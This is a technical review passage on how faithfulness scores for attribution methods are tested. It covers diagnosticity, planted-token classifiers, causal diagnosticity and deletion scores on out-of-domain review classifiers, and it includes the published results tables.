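Guide Labs built the language model Steerling-8B to satisfy such conditions. The model learned to restore randomly masked tokens throughout pre-training, which extends the idea of masked fine-tuning to the whole training process. Guide Labs reports benchmark results within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size that used two to sixteen times as much computation.

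Agreement is exact for concept explanations, because the model computes its output as a sum of contributions from the concepts and a remainder. It is not guaranteed for input-token explanations. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* defines a token's attribution as the change in output when a mask replaces it, but calculates it with integrated gradients from the mask embedding to the token's embedding. These attributions add up to the effect of masking all the explained tokens together, but each one need not match the effect of masking its token alone. The path also passes through mixtures of a mask and a word, whereas the model was trained only on complete masks and complete words. All four of the paper's interpretability measures concern the concepts, so they do not show how well the token attributions predict the effect of masking.

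The validity condition covers the kind of edit but not the kind of text. If a classifier is trained on masked film reviews but not on restaurant reviews, it is unclear from the definition whether a masked restaurant review counts as an input that the classifier's training supports.

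## How the faithfulness scores themselves are tested

Deletion scores and their modified versions often rank different explanations first. Since the true attributions are unknown, researchers test a score by constructing cases where they know, or can reasonably assume, that one explanation is better than another. They then check whether the better explanation scores better.

### Real attributions against random ones

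Chan and colleagues call their version of this check diagnosticity. Take two explanations of the same prediction, $u$ and $v$, of which $u$ is the more faithful. The diagnosticity of a score $F$ is the probability that $F$ also places $u$ above $v$:

$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v)$$

It is impossible to be certain which of two explanations is more faithful, so the paper tests the scores on pairs in which one very likely is. In each pair, explanation $u$ comes from an attribution method, and explanation $v$ gives every token a random number between 0 and 1. The paper argues that $u$ should nearly always be more faithful because attribution methods, unlike random numbers, draw on the model's behaviour.

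They built 8,000 pairs for each combination of three datasets and two classifiers, BERT and an older convolutional network (CNN). For each pair, they picked one of six attribution methods at random: LIME, occlusion, two versions of the gradient and two of integrated gradients. The table gives the average diagnosticity over film-review sentences, full film reviews and news articles.

| Score | BERT | CNN |
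|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% |
| Monotonicity | 73.3% | 74.9% |
| Fraction of tokens needed to flip the label | 67.6% | 64.0% |
| Correlation with separate deletions | 66.9% | 71.0% |
| Label flip after deleting the top token | 8.1% | 10.5% |

Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, partly because these need few model runs. In their tests, monotonicity did almost as well as sufficiency. This is surprising because random rankings got the best monotonicity scores in Zhou and Shah's experiment. The two studies used different versions of monotonicity and different classifiers, so a good result in one setting may not carry over to another.

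The 77% is also hard to interpret, because the random explanation may actually be the better one in some pairs. If this is true of a share $\varepsilon$ of the pairs, a perfect faithfulness score would have a measured diagnosticity of only $1 - \varepsilon$. A result of 77% could therefore come from a score that misjudges 23% of the pairs, or from a perfect score tested on pairs where the random explanation is better 23% of the time. Chan and colleagues prove that the measured value differs from the true one by at most $\varepsilon$, but they assume that $\varepsilon$ is small and do not measure it.

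### Ties count as failures

The 8.1% in the last row looks far worse than guessing because most pairs tie, and a pair counts as a success only if the real explanation gets a strictly better value. Ties are common because this score can only be 1 (the label flipped) or 0 (it did not), and deleting a single word rarely flips a label.

For example, suppose that deleting the top-ranked word flips the label in 10% of texts for real attributions and in 2% for random ones, independently of each other. The real explanation scores higher in 9.8% of the pairs, the random one scores higher in 1.8%, and the other 88.4% are ties. The diagnosticity is 9.8%, although the real explanation scores higher in 84% of the pairs that don't tie. If a share $t$ of the pairs tie and each explanation is equally likely to score higher in the rest, the diagnosticity is $(1-t)/2$, so chance is 50% only when there are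 no ties.

This matters for the results in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, which compares the usual "hard" scores with soft ones that erase parts of embeddings. The paper uses five attribution methods and counts successes with the same strict rule.

| Score | SST sentences | AG News | Evidence Inference | MultiRC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard comprehensiveness | 0.409 | 0.416 | 0.315 | 0.434 | 0.394 |
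| Soft comprehensiveness | 0.431 | 0.649 | 0.628 | 0.406 | 0.529 |
| Hard sufficiency | 0.384 | 0.385 | 0.344 | 0.282 | 0.349 |
| Soft sufficiency | 0.467 | 0.294 | 0.560 | 0.527 | 0.462 |

Three of the four averages are below 0.5. Ties are possible because the formulas clamp negative drops to zero. Two rationales both get a comprehensiveness of zero if removing each one separately leaves the classifier at least as confident as before. The hard scores average over five rationale lengths, so a tie normally requires this at every length. The paper does not report how many pairs tied. Random guessing would average 0.394 if 21% of the pairs tied and 0.349 if 30% did, so we can't conclude from these averages that the hard scores are worse than guessing.

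Ties may not be the whole explanation, because random rationales sometimes scored higher than the attribution methods' rationales. On one medical abstract, the top 20% of tokens according to DeepLift contained many repetitions of "aliskiren" (a drug), "from" and "in". The random rationale was more varied and had the higher hard comprehensiveness, 0.853 compared with 0.813. Long rationales caused a related problem on MultiRC, where increasing their coverage from 20% to 30% of the text raised both hard scores but lowered the scores' diagnosticity. The researchers suggest that a sufficiently large random selection contains enough information to be hard to outscore.

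Chan and colleagues also tested hard comprehensiveness for BERT on SST and AG News, and measured its diagnosticity at 75.4% and 74.2%, compared with 40.9% and 41.6% in the later study. Besides the clamping, the two studies differ in their attribution methods. The later one left out LIME and occlusion, which both find important words by deleting them, and added attention, input times gradient and DeepLift. Diagnosticity therefore depends on the attribution methods as well as the score, so quoting it as a fixed property of the score is risky.

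Some of the soft scores' gain from 0.394 to 0.529 may also come from differences in how much text each attribution method erases. Huang and Chan found that a related soft score depends heavily on this amount. The soft scores' diagnosticity, by contrast, hardly depends on which method supplies the real explanation. On AG News, soft comprehensiveness ranges only from 0.640 to 0.658 across the five methods, while the hard version ranges from 0.314 to 0.512. One would expect more variation if the soft score measured how well each method ranks the words.

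### Planting words that the classifier must use

Diagnosticity assumes that attribution methods work better than random numbers. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, tested attribution methods directly by training classifiers to rely on planted words. They enlarged each dataset by 20% with copies of existing texts into which they had inserted artificial tokens. The tokens alone determined the label of these copies, according to one of three rules:

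- *Single token:* "#0" means class 0 and "#1" means class 1.
- *Token in context:* the same tokens determine the class, but only if a further special token is also present.
- *Ordered pair:* both tokens are present, and whichever comes first gives the class.

For the two more complex rules, the researchers also inserted one of the tokens into some ordinary texts without changing their labels, so a single token was not enough to predict the class.

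They then checked that the classifiers had learned the rules. On new texts with planted tokens, every classifier trained on the enlarged data was at least 99.7% accurate. Classifiers trained only on the original data got 50%, so nothing else in the texts could predict these labels. A faithful attribution method should therefore rank the planted tokens at the top.

The next table shows the results for full-length IMDB film reviews. Each number is the share of top-ranked tokens that were planted, looking at the top token for the first rule and the top two for the others.

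| Attribution method | LSTM, single | LSTM, context | LSTM, pair | BERT, single | BERT, context | BERT, pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Average of the gradient's elements | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Input times gradient | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
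| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

The best method depends on the classifier. For ordered pairs, input times gradient is the best of these methods on the LSTM, well ahead of the size of the gradient, but on BERT the size of the gradient is almost twice as accurate as input times gradient. Accuracy also depends on the rule. On the LSTM, input times gradient finds the single token every time, but its precision falls to 0.35 when a second token has to be present.

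Small implementation details also had large effects. For BERT and a single planted token, the score for integrated gradients rose from 0.59 to 0.99 when the baseline was mask tokens instead of zeros. All the numbers come from one training run per classifier, so differences much smaller than this may be due to chance.

The results weaken the assumption behind diagnosticity. Chan and colleagues counted the average of the gradient's elements among their "relatively faithful" methods. On the LSTM, this method ranked the single planted token in a film review 152nd on average, while random numbers ranked it 120th. This is probably because positive and negative elements partly cancel, so a decisive word can end up anywhere in the ranking. Two methods in the study of soft scores, input times gradient and integrated gradients with a zero baseline, ranked a single planted token first in only 29% of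 the short film-review sentences when the classifier was BERT. Random numbers would do worse, but in many texts the random explanation could still be just as good. A faithfulness score may therefore have low diagnosticity because of flaws in the attribution methods, not in the score.

Bastings and colleagues did not calculate deletion scores, but their classifiers would suit a test of them. On BERT, a good score should rate attribution by the size of the gradient far above attribution by the average of its elements. The main limitation is that a planted rule is unusually simple, so a method that finds "#0" may still misrepresent a classifier that weighs dozens of ordinary words.

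*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) inserts sentiment words to evaluate attributions to features inside a language model rather than to words. It first checks whether the measured output moves in the known direction after the insertion, and treats this as a precondition for any claim about faithfulness. Studies of deletion scores could likewise test the measurement before using it to compare explanations.

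### Two models with the same answer for different reasons

Random numbers make a poor contrast for explanations written in sentences, because random text is not a credible explanation. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, instead edit what a language model treats as fact. In one example, they edit one copy of a model to treat Rihanna as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both copies should answer "No" when asked whether Rihanna is a singer. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is then faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second. Causal diagnosticity is the share of such pairs in which the faithful explanation receives a strictly higher score.

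The main experiments made the edits by putting the new facts in the prompt. Zaman and Srivastava tested seven scores, none of which deletes words from the input and measures the change as comprehensiveness does:

- CC-SHAP compares the input words that contributed to the answer with those that contributed to the explanation.
- Simulatability measures whether the explanation helps another model predict the answer.
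- Counterfactual edits insert a word into the question. If the answer changes, a faithful explanation should mention the new word.
- Four tests alter the reasoning that the model writes before its answer, by cutting it short, replacing it with dots, adding mistakes or paraphrasing it. They then measure how the answer changes.

In the table, the first number in each cell is for Qwen2.5-7B and the second for Gemma-2-9B.

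| Score | Fact-checking | Analogies | Counting objects | Multi-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP, explanation after the answer | 0.554 / 0.540 | 0.345 / 0.898 | 0.551 / 0.466 | 0.475 / 0.560 |
| Simulatability | 0.013 / 0.077 | 0.008 / 0.007 | 0.011 / 0.011 | 0.005 / 0.020 |
| Counterfactual edits | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 |
| Cutting the reasoning short | 0.752 / 0.416 | 0.501 / 0.300 | 0.468 / 0.286 | 0.490 / 0.465 |
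| Replacing it with dots | 0.824 / 0.280 | 0.554 / 0.551 | 0.432 / 0.266 | 0.515 / 0.470 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.493 / 0.405 | 0.580 / 0.599 | 0.579 / 0.417 | 0.440 / 0.550 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 / 0.563 | 0.561 / 0.509 | 0.609 / 0.581 | 0.510 / 0.535 |
| CC-SHAP, reasoning before the answer | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.318 / 0.939 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.490 / 0.540 |

Paraphrasing was the most reliable, scoring above 0.5 in all eight cases, though significantly so in only five. No score was significantly above 0.5 on multi-step reasoning, which had only 200 examples. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that the results for shortened reasoning may partly reflect incomplete sentences unlike the model's training data, a problem that deleting words also causes.

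Ties also cause the zeros for counterfactual edits. When the researchers turned the four reasoning tests into yes-or-no scores, the result for the test that replaces the reasoning with dots fell from 0.824 to 0.008 for Qwen on fact-checking. They conclude that continuous scores are more diagnostic. That is true under their definition, but counting ties as failures would produce a large gap even if the yes-or-no scores were usually right when they distinguished between the explanations.

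The test also depends on the edits succeeding. To check this, Zaman and Srivastava measured whether the supposedly faithful explanation was more predictable to each edited model than the unfaithful one. It was in nearly all the fact-checking cases but in fewer than half the analogy cases, probably because the analogy edits contradicted well-known facts about capital cities. The very different CC-SHAP results for analogies, 0.345 and 0.898, are therefore hard to interpret.

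A similar test for highlighted words would need two classifiers that give a review the same label, one because of "superb" and the other because of "wonderful". Each set of highlights would look plausible but would be wrong for the other classifier. Matching each set to its classifier would be harder than telling real highlights from random ones, and closer to the choice that users of attribution methods face.

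### A classifier with nothing to find

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained BERT and the newer ModernBERT on artificial texts with random labels. In one dataset, each text was a random ordering of punctuation marks. The classifiers performed at about chance level. Any consistent pattern in the highlights, such as more highlighting of words at the beginning, therefore could not reflect a real connection between those words and the labels.

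Plain gradients strongly favored certain token positions. Kamp and colleagues measured how far the positions of the top-ranked tokens were from an even spread, on a scale from 0 to 1. For BERT on the punctuation texts, the distance was 0.44 for plain gradients, the largest of the six methods. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness did not reveal this preference. With only the top token as the rationale, comprehensiveness was between 0.00 and 0.01 for every method on both models. Sufficiency was between −0.03 and 0.00 on BERT and between −0.07 and 0.00 on ModernBERT.

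These results, a sufficiency and a comprehensiveness of zero, are what one would expect from a classifier whose output hardly responds to the text. If the probability is about 0.5 for the full text, for the rationale alone and for the text without the rationale, every rationale gets about zero on both scores. Under the usual reading, the two results contradict each other, because zero is nearly perfect for sufficiency but very poor for comprehensiveness. Kamp and colleagues conclude that the scores cannot detect biased explanations of such a classifier, but suggest using them to check whether the classifier has learned anything.

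The averages may also hide larger effects. The paper describes both scores as changes in the probability of the correct label, and here the correct labels are random. If deleting tokens lowers the probability of the predicted label by 0.3 in every text, the probability of the correct label falls by 0.3 in about half of the texts and rises by 0.3 in the others, so the average change is near zero. DeYoung and colleagues avoid this by using the predicted label.

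Carton and colleagues' normalization could inflate the score when a classifier barely responds to its input. Suppose the probability is 0.52 for the full text, 0.51 without the rationale and 0.50 for a blank text. The raw comprehensiveness is only 0.01, but dividing it by the 0.02 difference between the full and blank texts gives a normalized value of 0.5, which looks respectable.

A film-review classifier may also perform badly on restaurant reviews, but it has learned something. If it is unsure about most of them, raw scores are likely to be near zero. But if it confidently relies on words that mean something different in restaurant reviews, deleting those words can produce high scores even though the predictions are wrong. So we can't predict the scores from poor accuracy alone. Kamp and colleagues call for tests on models that have only partly learned a task, which would be closer to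 this situation.

### The objection that the scores are attribution methods too

*Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) argues that deletion tests cannot establish faithfulness. A test that deletes one word and records the change in probability makes the same calculation as occlusion, which is itself an attribution method. A test that deletes several words does the same for a group. The paper concludes that a good result shows only that two attribution methods agree.

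They demonstrated this with occlusion, Marg and HEDGE, using a BERT classifier for film-review sentences. Marg replaces a word with the likely alternatives that BERT predicts and averages the results. HEDGE scores groups of words by replacing everything outside a group with padding tokens. The table shows AOPC scores, where higher is better, for three ways of altering the text.

| Attribution method | Delete important words | Replace them with likely words | Pad unimportant words |
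|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.541 | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | 0.391 | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | 0.978 |

Each method came first in the test that most resembled it, so a researcher could make any of the three win by choosing the matching test. Ju and colleagues conclude that nobody should use such tests for quantitative comparisons.

The objection is strong when the differences between methods are small. It also applies to diagnosticity, because two of Chan and colleagues' six methods, LIME and occlusion, also rely on deletion. These methods should tend to get better deletion scores than random numbers do, even if deletion is a poor guide to what drives predictions on intact text.

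But the conclusion goes too far. The last column measures something different from the other two, because its scores come from altering the unimportant words, which is closer to sufficiency than to comprehensiveness. HEDGE was the worst method whether the important words were deleted or replaced, which suggests that some results do not depend on how the words are altered. A deletion test also measures a real response of the classifier, though that response alone is not a complete measure of faithfulness. Planted words avoid this circularity because the training data, rather than another attribution method, determine which words matter.

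Ju and colleagues identify another problem with tests that expect similar texts to have similar explanations. They trained a classifier that first selects about 20% of the words and then predicts from those words alone, so its selection shows which words it used. They then replaced up to 10% of the words in each sentence with close substitutes, without changing the prediction. For 31.8% of the sentences, they found a version in which the classifier selected none of the same words. An attribution method would be right to highlight different words in the two versions.

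Restaurant reviews differ from film reviews far more than this, so a change in the highlights between the two is even weaker evidence against an attribution method. To reduce the problem, Ju and colleagues suggest leaving out low-confidence predictions, where they expect the model's reasoning to be more random. On unfamiliar text, this could remove much of the sample and leave mainly the reviews most like the training data.

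### Could the tests work on another domain?

None of these tests used out-of-domain text. Both diagnosticity studies of deletion scores took their test texts from the same datasets as their training texts, and Bastings and colleagues also planted their tokens in in-domain text. Kamp and colleagues drew their training and test data from the same distribution. Zaman and Srivastava did not train classifiers on one source and test them on another. A diagnosticity of 77% on in-domain text therefore may not hold on out-of-domain text, especially since the share of ties may change.

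Planted words would be the easiest test to extend beyond the training domain. Researchers could train a film-review classifier with planted tokens, insert the same tokens into restaurant reviews, and check that the classifier still followed the rule linking tokens to labels almost perfectly. They would then know the most important words in both kinds of review. If the deletion scores for a ranking with the planted tokens at the top still differed between film and restaurant reviews, a loss of faithfulness would be unlikely to explain the difference.

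## The first test on out-of-domain reviews

Chrysostomou and Aletras used ordinary classifiers with no planted words, so they had no known answer to check the explanations against. They compared each classifier's deletion scores on held-out reviews from its training source with its scores on reviews from other sources. The scores were often higher on the unfamiliar reviews, although they had expected faithfulness to fall there, as accuracy usually does. The scores of randomly chosen words were often higher there too.

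### Six classifiers and twelve pairs

The experiment used BERT-base, the smaller of the two original versions of BERT, and six collections of reviews.

| Collection | Texts | Average length in tokens | Classes | Test texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | film-review sentences | 17 | 2 | 1,821 |
| IMDB | film reviews | 247 | 2 | 2,500 |
| Yelp | restaurant reviews | 153 | 2 | 38,000 |
| Music | Amazon reviews of digital music | 38 | 3 | 25,444 |
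| Pantry | Amazon reviews of groceries | 24 | 3 | 20,642 |
| Instruments | Amazon reviews of musical instruments | 65 | 3 | 34,702 |

The researchers fine-tuned a classifier on each collection and then applied it to the other two collections in the same half of the table. The SST classifier, for example, also read IMDB and Yelp reviews. This gives twelve out-of-domain pairs, two for each of the six classifiers. One group of three has two sets of film reviews and one of restaurant reviews, and the other has two sets of reviews about music and one about groceries. Chrysostomou and Aletras chose these groups to include both small shifts, between related collections, and large shifts, between more distant ones. The Amazon classifiers label reviews as negative, neutral or positive. In the Amazon collections, 87% to 94% of the test reviews belong to a single class, presumably the positive one.

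The explanations came from attention, scaled attention, input times gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLift. The random baseline assigned every token a random importance. The researchers used Carton and colleagues' normalized formulas, in which a higher value is better for both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. They left out remove-and-retrain tests because they wanted to evaluate each classifier as originally trained.

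The paper describes the scores as averages over rationales that cover 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens. But the published numbers only make sense if the average includes a fifth step that counts as zero, as in DeYoung and colleagues' formula. For scaled attention on SST, the sufficiency is 0.46, 0.55 and 0.68 at the three shorter lengths, and the overall score is 0.51. With four steps, the value at 50% would have to be 0.35, so half the sentence would support the prediction less well than a fifth of it. With five steps, it would be 0.86, which is more believable. The highest possible score is then 0.8 instead of 1. In the earlier example of 100 equally important tokens, the comprehensiveness would be 0.16 instead of 0.21. The extra step shrinks every score by the same factor, so it does not affect comparisons within the study.

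### Comprehensiveness usually rose, but sufficiency usually fell

The next table gives the published scores for the random baseline and two of the five attribution methods. F1 is the classifier's macro F1 on the full texts, averaged over five training runs.

| Trained on → tested on | F1 | Compr., random | Compr., DeepLift | Compr., scaled attention | Suff., random | Suff., DeepLift | Suff., scaled attention |
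|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SST → SST** | 90.1 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| SST → IMDB | 84.3 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| SST → Yelp | 87.9 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| **IMDB → IMDB** | 91.1 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| IMDB → SST | 85.8 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| IMDB → Yelp | 91.0 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
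| **Yelp → Yelp** | 96.9 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Yelp → SST | 86.8 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Yelp → IMDB | 88.6 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| **Music → Music** | 70.6 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Music → Instruments | 61.2 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| Music → Pantry | 64.6 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
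| **Pantry → Pantry** | 70.2 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| Pantry → Music | 59.5 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| Pantry → Instruments | 64.5 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| **Instruments → Instruments** | 71.5 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Instruments → Music | 61.3 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Instruments → Pantry | 68.2 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.39 |

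F1 was 0.1 to 10.7 points lower in all twelve out-of-domain pairs. Chrysostomou and Aletras report that sufficiency and comprehensiveness were still higher out of domain "in many cases". In their examples, both for the Yelp classifier, DeepLift's comprehensiveness rose from 0.16 in domain to 0.21 on SST and 0.23 on IMDB, and scaled attention's sufficiency rose from 0.32 in domain to 0.45 on SST.

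Across all the published scores, the rise was mostly in comprehensiveness. Five attribution methods and twelve pairs give 60 comparisons with the in-domain score for each metric. Comprehensiveness rose in 41 of them, fell in 17 and stayed the same in two. Sufficiency rose in 21, fell in 33 and stayed the same in six. Someone measuring only sufficiency would probably have reported that the hypothesis was mostly right.

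The random baseline shows the same split, with comprehensiveness rising in ten of the twelve pairs and sufficiency falling in eight. These changes contradict each other as measures of faithfulness but are compatible as descriptions of the classifier. Higher comprehensiveness means that deleting random words changes the prediction more, and lower sufficiency means that keeping only a few random words preserves it less well. In the seven pairs where both changes occurred, the classifier's predictions depended more on having the whole text.

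The pattern also differs between classifiers. For the classifier trained on instrument reviews, comprehensiveness fell in nine of ten comparisons and stayed level in the tenth, while sufficiency rose in all ten. For the one trained on IMDB, comprehensiveness rose in eight of ten comparisons and sufficiency never rose. A study of only one of these classifiers could have reached either conclusion, depending on which score it used.

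The changes in random comprehensiveness don't follow accuracy closely. The IMDB classifier did almost equally well on Yelp reviews (an F1 of 91.0, compared with 91.1 on its own domain), but its random comprehensiveness still rose from 0.16 to 0.21. The pantry classifier lost 10.7 points on music reviews, the largest loss, but its random comprehensiveness hardly changed. The changes don't follow similarity of subject either. SST and IMDB both contain film reviews, yet random comprehensiveness changed more when the classifier trained on one was tested on the other than when either was tested on restaurant reviews. The texts in the two film datasets differ greatly in length, averaging 17 tokens in SST and 247 in IMDB.

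Length can't be the only cause, however, because the values in the same table also differ when the test reviews stay the same and only the classifier changes. On Yelp reviews, for example, random words had a comprehensiveness of 0.12 for the classifier trained on Yelp and 0.21 for those trained on SST and IMDB. The classifier from another domain had the higher value in nine of the twelve possible comparisons. These comparisons have a weakness of their own, since they involve different classifiers.

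### Subtracting the random score

A random rationale contains no information about the classifier, so it should be no more faithful on restaurant reviews than on film reviews. If its score is higher on restaurant reviews, the increase must come from how the classifier responds to deletions on those reviews. An attribution method whose score rises by the same amount has not necessarily become more faithful. This is a reason to report a random baseline with every out-of-domain score.

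With the IMDB classifier, for example, DeepLift's comprehensiveness rose from 0.25 on IMDB to 0.33 on SST, but the random score rose more, from 0.16 to 0.27. DeepLift's excess over random therefore fell from 0.09 to 0.06.

These differences come from subtracting the paper's published scores; the paper does not tabulate them. For each method, the table below shows how many out-of-domain pairs had a higher or lower score than in domain, and how many had a higher or lower excess over random. Where the higher and lower counts add up to less than 12, the remaining pairs showed no change at two decimal places.

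| Method | Comprehensiveness, higher / lower | Its excess, higher / lower | Sufficiency, higher / lower | Its excess, higher / lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled attention | 7 / 5 | 6 / 5 | 7 / 5 | 6 / 5 |
| Attention | 10 / 2 | 6 / 5 | 5 / 7 | 6 / 5 |
| DeepLift | 8 / 3 | 3 / 7 | 3 / 5 | 5 / 6 |
| Input times gradient | 8 / 4 | 3 / 8 | 3 / 8 | 2 / 7 |
| Integrated gradients | 8 / 3 | 3 / 6 | 3 / 8 | 2 / 7 |

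For comprehensiveness, subtracting the random score reverses the overall result. The raw score rose in 41 of 60 comparisons, but the excess over the random score rose in only 21 and fell in 31. For sufficiency, the excess also rose in 21 and fell in 30. The two scores disagree much less after the subtraction.

The excess usually shrank out of domain for input times gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLift, but for the two attention methods it grew about as often as it shrank. Averaged over the collections, scaled attention's excess in comprehensiveness rose from 0.21 in domain to 0.23 out of domain, while DeepLift's fell from about 0.02 to 0.01. DeepLift's excess grew in three pairs, all with classifiers for which it had scored below random in domain, and it still did not beat random out of domain.

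Many of these changes are small. The published scores have two decimals, so rounding alone can move a change in the excess by up to 0.02. Among changes larger than that, DeepLift's excess in comprehensiveness fell in five pairs and rose in two, while scaled attention's rose in six and fell in three. Rounding is therefore unlikely to explain the difference between the two methods. Chrysostomou and Aletras give standard deviations for the F1 scores but not for the faithfulness scores, so it is unclear how much the excess would vary between training runs.

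### Methods that do not beat random words

The clearest failures occurred when the classifier trained on instrument reviews was tested on pantry reviews. Random words had a comprehensiveness of 0.27, compared with 0.22 for attention, 0.25 for DeepLift, 0.27 for input times gradient and 0.29 for integrated gradients. Only scaled attention, at 0.51, scored far above the random baseline. Sufficiency results were similar for the Yelp classifier on SST, where input times gradient, integrated gradients and random words all scored 0.41.

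Methods sometimes failed to beat random words in domain too. Across both scores, a method tied with or scored below random words in 18 of 120 out-of-domain comparisons (15%) and in six of 60 in-domain ones (10%). DeepLift was below random on both scores when the music and pantry classifiers were tested on reviews from their own domains. A random baseline would therefore be useful in domain as well.

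The failures are much more common for short rationales, and the averages partly hide this. With 2% of the tokens deleted, attention had lower comprehensiveness than random words in six of the twelve out-of-domain pairs. DeepLift was also lower in six and tied in three more. For the instruments classifier on pantry reviews, random deletion at this length scored 0.19, while attention scored 0.04 and DeepLift 0.08. Pantry reviews average 24 tokens, so 2% is roughly one token in a typical review. A person who looks only at the most strongly highlighted word would get a worse explanation from these two methods than the overall scores suggest.

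Scaled attention had the highest overall score for every classifier and every collection, on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Chrysostomou and Aletras take this as a sign that it gives the most faithful explanations. Its advantage was smallest when the Yelp classifier was tested on SST, where its sufficiency was 0.45, compared with 0.44 for DeepLift and 0.41 for random words. With 2% rationales, it scored 0.46 on this pair, just below random words at 0.47. In most other pairs, scaled attention was well ahead.

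### What the random baseline can establish

Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend considering an attribution method for out-of-domain explanations only if it scores above the random baseline. They add that the further above the baseline a method scores, the more faithful its explanations are. In the 2022 doctoral thesis *Model Interpretability for Natural Language Processing Applications*, Chrysostomou presents the same experiment and concludes that the two scores are not reliable out of domain.

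Beating random words is a reasonable minimum requirement for an attribution method. If a method fails, its score provides no evidence that its ranking reflects the classifier's behavior. Passing is weak evidence, since a ranking can be better than random and still miss most of the words that matter. The random baseline adds little computation, because it needs no gradients and only as many classifier runs as any one attribution method.

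The claim that a larger distance means more faithfulness is harder to accept, at least for comparisons between domains. The linear models of Edin and colleagues show that, even for correct attributions, the distance depends on how many features a model relies on. A classifier might rely on one strong word in a restaurant review and on several weaker ones in a film review, and correct explanations would then have a larger excess over the random score on the restaurant review. Subtracting the random score removes a general rise in sensitivity to deletion, but it does not put the two domains on a common scale.

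The distance can also be measured as a difference or a ratio, and the two sometimes give opposite results. For the music classifier, scaled attention's comprehensiveness was 0.32 on music and 0.46 on pantry reviews, while the random scores were 0.13 and 0.21. The difference therefore grows from 0.19 to 0.25, but the ratio falls from about 2.5 to 2.2. Whether scaled attention became more faithful on pantry reviews would depend on which measure is used, and the recommendation does not specify one.

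A fair baseline must also delete as much text as the methods it is compared with. The 2022 study meets this condition because every method and the baseline use the same percentages. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which counts how often deletions change a prediction, explicitly matches the number of randomly chosen tokens to the average number deleted for the explanations.

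### Words from the classifier's own domain

The paper also compares highlights from different classifiers on the same review. All of them come from scaled attention.

| Review | Classifier trained on the same source | Classifiers trained on other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Instruments: "Work great and sound good" | "sound good" | Music: "sound good"; Pantry: mostly "Work great" |
| Pantry: "Delicious and at a good price. would recommend." | "Delicious" | Music and Instruments: "good" and "would recommend" |
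| SST: "A painfully funny ode to bad behavior" | "funny" | IMDB: "funny"; Yelp: mostly "behavior" |
| Yelp: "The kouign-amann is so amazing … must taste to appreciate" | "must taste" | SST and IMDB: "amazing" |

Chrysostomou and Aletras conclude that a classifier's highlights are mainly terms common in its training domain. For example, "delicious" is typical of grocery reviews, and the classifiers trained on music and instruments relied on praise that fits any product. The researchers suggest that classifiers transfer poorly because they have come to rely on specific features of their training data.

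These highlights may still be faithful, since if "delicious" rarely appeared in the training data, the classifier may well rely on "good" and "would recommend" instead. The third example can also be interpreted in other ways, since "behavior" is not an obvious restaurant word.

The appendix allows a rough check on how typical the examples are. For each collection, the researchers measured how many top-ranked tokens a classifier from another domain shared with the in-domain classifier on the same reviews. Over the whole collection of instrument reviews, with scaled attention and 10% rationales, the pantry classifier shared 40% of its top tokens with the instruments classifier and the music classifier shared 24%, the opposite of what the first example suggests. The order was the same at 2% and 20%. The third example fits its collection better, since the overlap on SST sentences was 32% for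 the IMDB classifier and 19% for the Yelp classifier.

The overlap depends even more on the attribution method. With 10% rationales, classifiers from different domains shared 56% to 69% of their top tokens under integrated gradients, 16% to 46% under scaled attention, and 11% to 33% under DeepLift, compared with 10% to 17% for random rankings. A set of examples based on integrated gradients would probably have shown much smaller differences between the classifiers. High overlap could mean that the classifiers use the same words, or that integrated gradients responds mainly to properties of the text that affect every fine-tuned BERT similarly. The overlap alone can't distinguish these possibilities, and scaled attention, whose highlights change more between classifiers, has better deletion scores.

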